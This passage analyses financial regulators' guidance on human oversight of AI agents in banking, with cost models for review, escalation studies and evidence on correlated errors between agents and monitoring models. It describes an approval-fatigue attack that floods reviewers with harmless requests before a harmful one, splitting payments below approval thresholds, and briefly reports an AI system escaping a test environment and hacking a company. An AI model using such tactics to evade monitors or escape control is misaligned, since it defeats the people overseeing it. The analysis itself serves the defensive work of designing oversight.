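One of them, Stephen T, warned that attackers could cause approval fatigue on purpose by having an agent submit many harmless requests until reviewers approved by reflex, and then slipping in a harmful one. The draft's check for rubber-stamping might miss this. Suppose a reviewer normally gets 20 requests a day and refuses the only bad one, an approval rate of 95 per cent. If an attacker adds 180 harmless requests, the rate rises to 99.5 per cent when the reviewer still catches the bad one and to 100 per cent when the reviewer misses it. A careful reviewer approving good requests could produce either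 rate. The jump from 20 requests to 200 is a much better warning, so a firm should limit how many requests one agent can send to one reviewer.

Stephen T also pointed out that activity can look harmless to each bank and still be dangerous in total. If a criminal's agents send 9,000 euros through each of 50 banks that require approval above 10,000, they move 450,000 euros without any approval. No bank can detect this by reviewing only its own transactions, however carefully. The draft recommends that firms share information about threats and incidents, which helps if they do it quickly enough. A payment network or a public authority may be better placed to see the pattern.

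### What changed by October

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the draft and the final version. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB cited responses to the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. Policymakers had also become more worried after OpenAI's technology escaped a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

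CNA reports three main changes. The final version describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. It advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. It also drops the suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The draft advice on triggers already suggested defining which actions need approval. The final version adds that firms should set the conditions clearly and in advance. "High risk" is too vague a trigger because someone or something has to decide whether a payment qualifies, and if the agent decides, it controls its own supervision. A firm could instead require approval for any payment of more than 10,000 euros to an account the bank has never paid before, which leaves the agent nothing to interpret.

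The draft's comparison of agents to employees had some merit, because several of the human resources controls it recommended adapting for agents transfer well. A new employee gets an individual login and only the access the job requires, and loses both on leaving. Another part of the draft recommended individual identities and minimal access for agents, so dropping the comparison need not weaken either control.

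Other parts of the comparison are misleading, because an agent has no job to lose and its behaviour can change much faster than a person's. The final version replaces the comparison with a warning that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. It adds that agents' "actions and capabilities" can change when they receive new tools or prompts, a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). An agent's past performance is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave after such a change. A bank that relaxes approval requirements as an agent builds up a good record should restore them when the agent's tools or prompts change, at least until the bank has repeated its tests.

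### Britain, Singapore and the United States

National regulators have so far relied on broad existing rules and added guidance about AI. In Britain, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October, including 20 short case studies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that the FCA committed in March to publishing them, after a parliamentary committee recommended it. The FCA calls the examples of good practice "illustrative, non-exhaustive", so a firm does not break a rule merely by doing something else.

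The publication covers AI that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in another product, as well as tools that staff use to support their own decisions. A lender can sometimes avoid the European restrictions on automated decisions by having an officer actually make the decision, but the FCA would still be interested in its software.

The Consumer Duty, an older and binding set of FCA rules, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether a person or software deals with them. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the FCA criticises rigid automated processes that create barriers for vulnerable customers, and warns firms against relying too heavily on language models to spot signs of vulnerability without proper testing.

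That warning applies to one of the FSB's own examples. In the draft, staff take over from a chatbot when software detects that the customer is frustrated or that there are more requests than the chatbot can handle. A recently bereaved customer who politely agrees to unsuitable terms may meet neither condition. Staff can't step in if the software doesn't alert them, so the firm needs to test how often it misses cases that need a human.

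The FCA thinks its existing framework provides the foundation for responsible use of AI, and the Mills Review took a similar view. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggested in 2026 that agents may require regulatory reform. These positions are compatible, because a duty to treat customers well can apply to agents as written, while a payment rule that requires the customer to see the exact amount and payee is hard to apply to an agent that buys things while the customer is asleep.

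Singapore has gone further in writing guidance specifically for AI. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk. MAS has also turned to runtime safeguards for agentic finance, which act while an agent is working. These usefully complement approval before launch, because an agent's tools and prompts can change afterwards. Influence also runs from MAS to the international practices, since Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, led the group that prepared them, according to a press release from the FSB (2026).

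American banking agencies approach AI partly through model risk, the danger that a bank's model is wrong or that the bank misuses it. For many years their main guidance was the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 from 2011, which calls for independent validation of models. The agencies revised their guidance in 2026. Devin, another individual who responded to the FSB, says the new version still emphasises governance based on risk. Such guidance is not legally binding, but the agencies can still act against a bank whose practices are unsafe.

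Banks typically list their models, validate each one and give each an owner. This works better for a credit score than for a group of agents. Ramasamy S, who also responded to the FSB, argues that the unit of risk is "not the model but the hand-off between agents". Suppose one agent correctly records a household income of $90,000 from an application, but the label "household" is lost when it passes the figure to a second agent. The second agent correctly calculates what a person earning $90,000 can afford, but the applicant earns only $40,000. Both agents would pass their own tests, and neither owner would be responsible for the mistake. A bank could catch it by testing the whole process on applications with known answers, and by giving that process an owner too.

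Elsewhere, too, the binding rules are mostly general, and the advice on agents is not binding. American brokers must follow FINRA's supervision rule but not its suggestions about agents. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring will be an exception once they take effect, because they are binding and written for AI.

### What a senior manager would have to show

All these regulators want a firm to answer for what its AI does, and the FSB's draft extends this to individuals even when machines do the monitoring. British law is a good test of that position because senior managers at financial firms have a personal duty of responsibility under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator can punish a manager if the firm broke a requirement, the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position.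 The regulator has to prove all three, but in practice a manager without evidence of reasonable steps is in a weak position.

Suppose a British bank's agent decides whether customers get refunds. On a Friday night, its provider updates the underlying model, and the agent begins to misread one of the bank's rules. By Monday morning it has refused 4,000 refunds that customers were owed. A second AI model monitoring the agent raised no alert. No approval trigger based on value went off either, because refusing a refund moves no money.

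The bank has probably broken the Consumer Duty, but if one senior manager runs customer service, another runs technology and a third manages suppliers, each can blame the others. The FSB's draft recommends a table that shows who is responsible for a system at each stage of its life. The bank would need to have drawn up this table before the failure and included a line for updates that the provider makes.

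The manager for customer service was asleep when most of the refusals went out, and nobody could reasonably expect her to have read them. Her defence would rest on the arrangements she made beforehand:

| Point at issue | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of oversight | An assessment from before launch that considered wrongful refusals | A general policy that AI needs suitable oversight |
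| The limits on the agent | Logs of actions that software blocked | Instructions telling the agent what not to do |
| The monitoring model | Its results on planted errors, repeated after each update | A long period with few alerts |
| Human review | Decisions that reviewers changed, with their reasons | A large number of approvals |
| The provider's updates | Advance notice, and tests before the bank used the new version | The provider's assurance that it tests its models |
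| The power to stop | A timed drill at a weekend | A kill switch that nobody has tried |

A British precedent suggests that a supplier's assurance is not enough. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 over the bank's disastrous move to a new computer system in 2018. It found that he had not made sure the bank obtained sufficient assurance that its supplier was ready, and so had broken a related rule requiring senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their business compliant.

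The evidence about the monitoring model is the hardest to collect. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in an ordinary week, ten of them wrong, and the monitor flags nine of the ten along with 1 per cent of the correct decisions. Staff then have about 109 alerts to read instead of 10,000 decisions, but those alerts don't include the error the monitor missed. If staff also check 300 of the 9,891 decisions without an alert, they have only about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Random checks are good for catching a fault that affects thousands of customers, but they are a poor way to measure how many errors the monitor catches in a normal week. If the bank plants 100 errors and the monitor finds 90, it probably catches between 82 and 95 per cent of errors like those.

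If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, even that result would be out of date after Friday's update, because both may now misread the rule in the same way. A simple count of refusals would avoid this problem. If the agent normally refuses 20 per cent of requests and refused 60 per cent on Saturday, a fixed limit could have stopped it and alerted someone.

It is unclear how much evidence would be enough. Devin asked the FSB to consider specifying the evidence that makes an important AI-assisted decision defensible. With such a standard, managers would know what to collect, but firms might collect only that and stop looking for other problems. Without one, a regulator decides after a failure whether the evidence was enough, and by then the missing control is easy to see. Guidance from 2026 will probably shape that judgement, because once the FSB and others have published advice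 on oversight, a manager can hardly claim that nobody could have thought of triggers or planted errors.

Holding a manager accountable therefore works when it covers choices she could actually make, such as what the agent may do, who monitors it and what happens when it changes. It is unfair, and a poor deterrent, if she answers for a system she could not control. If the provider would not give notice of updates, she could not have tested them in time, but she could have had staff decide every refusal the agent proposed. If the agent proposed refusing 20 per cent of 10,000 weekly requests, staff would have 2,000 decisions to make each week. At five minutes each, these would take about 167 hours, the full working week of four or five people.

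## Deciding which actions need a person and what guards the rest

The bank with the refund agent would need four or five people just to decide on the refusals the agent proposed. It could avoid most of that work by relying on other controls, such as those used for stock trades and payments, but those controls do different things. Before removing a person from a checkpoint, a firm should know which of the four jobs that person was doing and what will replace them in each.

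### What each substitute can take over

| Substitute | Catches errors | Prevents one party from acting alone | Makes a person responsible | Records who agreed to what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Partly, if a rule can detect them | Partly, if someone else sets the limits | No | Partly, by logging what they block |
| Mandates | Partly, if the action breaks the terms | Partly, because the agent cannot widen the terms | No | Yes, for the terms |
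| Kill switch | No, but it can limit the harm | No | No | No |
| Independent automated review | Partly, except for shared mistakes | Partly, if the maker does not control it | No | Partly, because no person agreed |
| Reversible release | Partly, if they show up early | No | No | No |
| Sampling | Partly, and usually afterwards | Partly, by deterring people | No | Partly, for the sampled actions |
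| Records | No, but they help people find errors later | Partly, by deterring people | No | Yes |
| Named responsibility | Partly, by giving someone a reason to check | No | Yes | Partly, by identifying the owner |

No substitute for human approval catches every kind of error, so firms have to combine several. An agent that pays suppliers might have a limit on its daily total and a list of permitted suppliers that only another department can change. A mistaken payment of 300 euros to a listed supplier would pass both controls, but someone who compared a sample of payments with the invoices might find it.

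Records are useful only if people can reconstruct a decision from them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product and settle about four in five cases automatically. The system logged the agents' use of tools, but an internal audit found that nobody could match the log entries to the applicants' cases.

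Only a named person can bear responsibility, because a penalty cannot make a limit, a log or a second model more careful. When a limit or a second model fails, a regulator has to ask who chose it, who set it and who should have tested it. A log can help answer these questions. A customer who signed a mandate may have to bear the loss from a bad purchase, but she isn't responsible for how the provider built the agent.

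A person can be responsible for 10,000 actions without approving each one, as a brokerage supervisor is for a team's emails. But the person needs power over the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a firm give the named owner the authority to stop, revise or narrow an action before making them accountable for it.

### When review is worth its cost

Once a firm has named someone, it can decide separately which actions that person or their staff should review. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *c* the cost of the review and the delay. Review prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* × *d*, so it pays when

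*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*.

Suppose an agent proposes a payment that has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $20,000. Without review, the average loss is $100. If a review costs $15, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors prevents an average of $60 in losses, so the review is worth paying for. A reviewer who catches 10 per cent prevents only $10, so the firm loses an average of $5 on each review.

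Human review breaks even here if reviewers refuse 15 per cent of dangerous commands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 per cent, so equally inattentive reviewers would not be worth their cost.

The same rule can set a value threshold, which the FSB left to firms. With these figures, review is worth its cost when an error would lose more than $5,000 if reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors, or more than $30,000 if they catch 10 per cent. The cost should also include good actions that reviewers stop. If they block one good payment in 100 and each block costs $500, this adds about $5 to the cost of every review.

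Applying the rule to each action separately can backfire, because *d* falls when reviewers have too much to read. If 2,000 payments a day pass the test but staff can read only 500 properly, sending them all 2,000 might push *d* below 15 per cent, and then none of the reviews would be worth doing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore advises firms to convert escalation rates into numbers of cases. Sending people 3 per cent of 10,000 daily actions means 300 cases a day, or 25 hours of work at five minutes each.

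Errors can also spread when an agent builds on its own unreviewed work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a model of the cost per action. If a share *a* of actions goes unreviewed, each causes an expected harm *h*, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread, the cost is

(1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*).

If errors do not spread, the firm should review every action when the harm *h* exceeds the review cost *c*, and none when *h* is lower. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when *h* is lower than *c*. In the book's example, *h* is a third of *c*, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

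The gain in that example is small. With a review cost of $15, the best policy costs about $11.10 per action, compared with $11.41 for no review. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so real reviewers would save less.

### What oversight costs

A widely repeated figure suggests that human oversight is the main expense of running an agent. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, says McKinsey found that oversight accounted for 70 to 75 per cent of a banking customer-service agent's variable run costs. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* gives the same figure, citing a later McKinsey report.

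The range comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, an article that draws on the consultancy's work with clients. The article presents it as typical of a customer-service task in banking, not as a measurement of one bank's agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, often make up another 20 to 25 per cent. The article gives no sample size or method for these figures, which exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent.

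Oversight's share of variable cost can also change even if oversight doesn't. Suppose that out of every $100 of variable cost, $70 goes on oversight and $25 on tokens. If token spending triples and reviewers do the same work, oversight's share falls to 47 per cent. Token spending could easily reach 20 per cent of banks' total labour costs, according to the McKinsey review that Bautzer describes in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*.

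To judge whether it reviews too much, a bank needs to know what each review costs in dollars and how much loss it prevents. Even an accurate share would not show this. Still, the high figure suggests a bank could save more by cutting unnecessary reviews than by finding cheaper tokens. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs.

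### Where the rule fails

Firms often do not know *p*. In the payment example, review by someone who catches 60 per cent of errors is worth its cost if more than 0.125 per cent of payments are wrong. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below that threshold, the firm would have to check about 2,400 payments without finding an error. It would have to start again if the provider replaced the model. A cautious firm could review every payment at first to protect itself while it collects the data.

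Some agents make so many errors that a precise estimate of their error rate hardly matters. The Tribune reports that one bank set a minimum accuracy of 80 per cent when it tested AI output for customer onboarding. If an agent that only just met that standard were wrong one time in five, paying the same reviewer $15 would be worthwhile for any action with more than $125 at stake.

Rare catastrophes are harder to handle. Suppose an action could cause a loss of $100 million. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors prevents an average loss of $60 per review if the chance of that loss is one in a million, but only $6 if it is one in ten million. Review is worth its cost in the first case but not in the second, and no firm can tell the two chances apart from its own records. The average is also a poor guide for a firm that the first loss would bankrupt, and a firm may ignore losses that fall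 on other people. Prohibiting such an action or making it technically impossible is better than relying on someone to refuse it.

The rule also treats *p* as fixed, although removing a checkpoint can raise it. A payments clerk who needs a colleague's approval may never try to steal. If the bank uses that clean record to justify dropping the approval requirement, it is relying on a risk it measured while the requirement was still deterring theft.

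Finally, a firm must provide any human review the law requires, even when the review costs more than it saves. For example, some EU credit applicants are entitled to have a person reconsider an automated refusal, and FINRA's current rule on retail communications requires a principal's approval. Firms can use the cost calculation to decide where to add review beyond what the law requires.

### When an agent should ask

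An agent may take thousands of actions a day, so software usually has to select which ones to send to a person. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), an agent escalates an action to a person if a rule prohibits it, if nobody can undo it, or if the agent is unsure whether it is allowed.

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), software first blocks prohibited actions, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person, including actions nobody foresaw. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lists permanently blocking a bank account among the actions that may need approval. A limit on payments would miss this action, because blocking an account moves no money.

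These conditions roughly measure *p* and *L*, but none of them measures *d*. An irreversible action may deserve human review, but the review achieves little if the reviewer cannot judge the action. The Business Times piece comes closer to covering *d* by calling for evidence of where intervention catches material problems or changes what the agent does.

According to Guda and colleagues, the main US guidance on model risk for banks, in the version regulators issued in April 2026, expressly excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks therefore cannot take from it a ready-made rule for when an agent's action needs human approval.

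Escalating to a person when uncertain works only if the agent can judge its own accuracy. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, including loan approvals. Each model predicted what the people had decided, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

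The models also had very different thresholds for escalating cases. One escalated half its cases when its accuracy was about 53 per cent, while others would have escalated most cases even when almost certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. A bank that replaced its agent's model could therefore change how many cases reached its staff without changing any rules.

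DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the best threshold from the same comparison of costs, but assume that the person is always right. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the agent should escalate when it is less than 75 per cent likely to be correct. GPT-5-mini followed this policy 65 per cent of the time with little reasoning and no information about costs, and 87 per cent with more reasoning and that information. Another model made almost no mistakes after special training, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy; otherwise it invented a figure. A firm should therefore supply the accuracy, *p*, from its own records where it can.

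The models in this study were mostly small or older, and the tasks had only two possible answers. Matching past human decisions is also a weak standard for loans, because those decisions may have been wrong.

Tests with regulated work are smaller still. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) describes one built from the FCA's handbook. It includes requests that an agent should pass to a specialist, such as a demand for a legal opinion. A rule-based supervisor blocked and escalated any answer that cited no provision. On 12 tasks with a simple baseline program, the supervisor raised the share of necessary escalations made from zero to 67 per cent, probably two out of three, and cut unsafe actions from 33 to 8 per cent.

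The results did not hold up with a language model. In two nearly identical runs on eight tasks, the model escalated every necessary case in one and half of them in the other, a difference of perhaps one case. Sarkar presents this variation as the main finding. The supervisor never intervened, because the model cited a provision whenever it answered. But an agent can cite a real provision when answering a question it should have left to a specialist. Sarkar wrote the answer key without help from a compliance professional.

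*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on 60 cases. The agent decided 39 correctly, four fewer than the simple classifier whose scores it used. An escalation rule sent cases to a person when the agent and the classifier clearly disagreed. It escalated two cases, both of which the agent had gotten wrong, but missed the agent's other 19 errors. The researchers designed the rule after seeing these cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

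A good test has to count both unnecessary and missed escalations. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the share of an agent's questions that were relevant with the share of obstacles it asked about, so an agent cannot score well by asking about everything. This suits a general benchmark, but a bank should weight the two errors by their costs, because an unnecessary question might cost it $15 and a missed one could cost $20,000.

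Escalation can also come too late. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. Staff could make up for the agent's limits when a request was beyond its abilities, though this took extra time. They were much less effective once the customer's mood had worsened. Staff who stepped in before the software alerted them could resolve problems and partly restore the customer's mood. The FSB's example of taking over when a customer seems frustrated may therefore bring in a person after much of the harm is done.

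### Checking a sample

Firms can check some of the actions that nobody approved. If 1 per cent of actions are faulty, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one fault is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

The sample size needed is almost the same whether the agent took 10,000 actions or a million. At $15 a check, a sample of 300 actions costs $4,500, compared with $150,000 for checking all 10,000.

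But firms usually sample actions after they have happened, and correct only the faults they find. If 100 of 10,000 actions were faulty, the 300 checks would find about three. The rest would remain unless the firm used those three to search for more. A sample without any faults doesn't rule out this many faulty actions either, because there is about a 5 per cent chance that the checks would miss all 100.

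Sampling is most useful when faults share a cause. The audit that Guda and colleagues describe found that agents had been using an outdated policy and demanding extra identity checks that customers no longer needed. Once a firm finds such a fault, it can correct the source to prevent later cases and look for customers already affected. Sampling is often enough for small, reversible actions.

Checking a random sample of actions is the best way to estimate how often an agent errs, but a poor way to catch the most serious mistakes. A firm can do both by sampling ordinary actions at random and having people review the riskiest ones before they take effect. Reid and colleagues would keep human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, that reach outside the organisation, or that the agent has low confidence in. The Tribune reports that McKinsey recommends sampling instead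 of checking every output as one way to cut costs, but warns that in regulated work this is also a compliance decision.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Automated review can cover every action, including those outside the sample, but its value depends on which errors it misses. If an agent errs in 2 per cent of 10,000 cases, a reviewer that misses 10 per cent of those errors leaves 20 uncaught. A reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots and misses 60 per cent leaves 120.

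The relevant miss rate is for errors this agent actually makes. A reviewer might catch 90 per cent of the mistakes that staff invented for a test but only 40 per cent of the agent's own.

Several studies have found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of hundreds of models, found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

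Buying better models may therefore make independent review harder to get. Asking more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the correct answer lost the vote when more models agreed on a wrong one.

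Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together exactly.)

The choice of models still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared repeated answers from pairs of models and measured how often both gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. The rate ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent across four example pairs. A low rate can reflect independent errors, but it can also mean that one model is much more accurate than the other.

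All these studies tested models on answering questions, but a model might notice a mistake in someone else's work that it would make itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review directly by having the model that had written the material and three models from other developers look for 150 planted errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. One review by the original model and one by a leading model from another company together found 56.7 per cent.

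The gain might come from the second model's ability rather than its independence. Where Song could compare them, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model. The two models in the mixed pair also shared some blind spots. If their misses had been unrelated, the two reviews would have found about 64 per cent of the errors.

The study is a preprint by a single author. The material was in Korean, software determined which findings matched the planted errors, and the records of the original model's reviews could not be checked against its raw output. The 56.7 per cent comes from one of the better combinations of runs, and even that pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. Adding a second model from another company therefore does not necessarily make review reliable.

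Giving an AI reviewer different information may help more than using a different model, as with the agent that checked interest calculations against a bank's published terms. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an external specification can only check code against itself.

A reviewer that catches more errors may also reject more good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged that correct code failed its requirements. A firm can measure both missed errors and false alarms by testing its reviewer on a mix of correct work and real errors that its agent has made. If people then have to sort the reviewer's good objections from its false alarms, the firm should count their time as a cost of the automated review.
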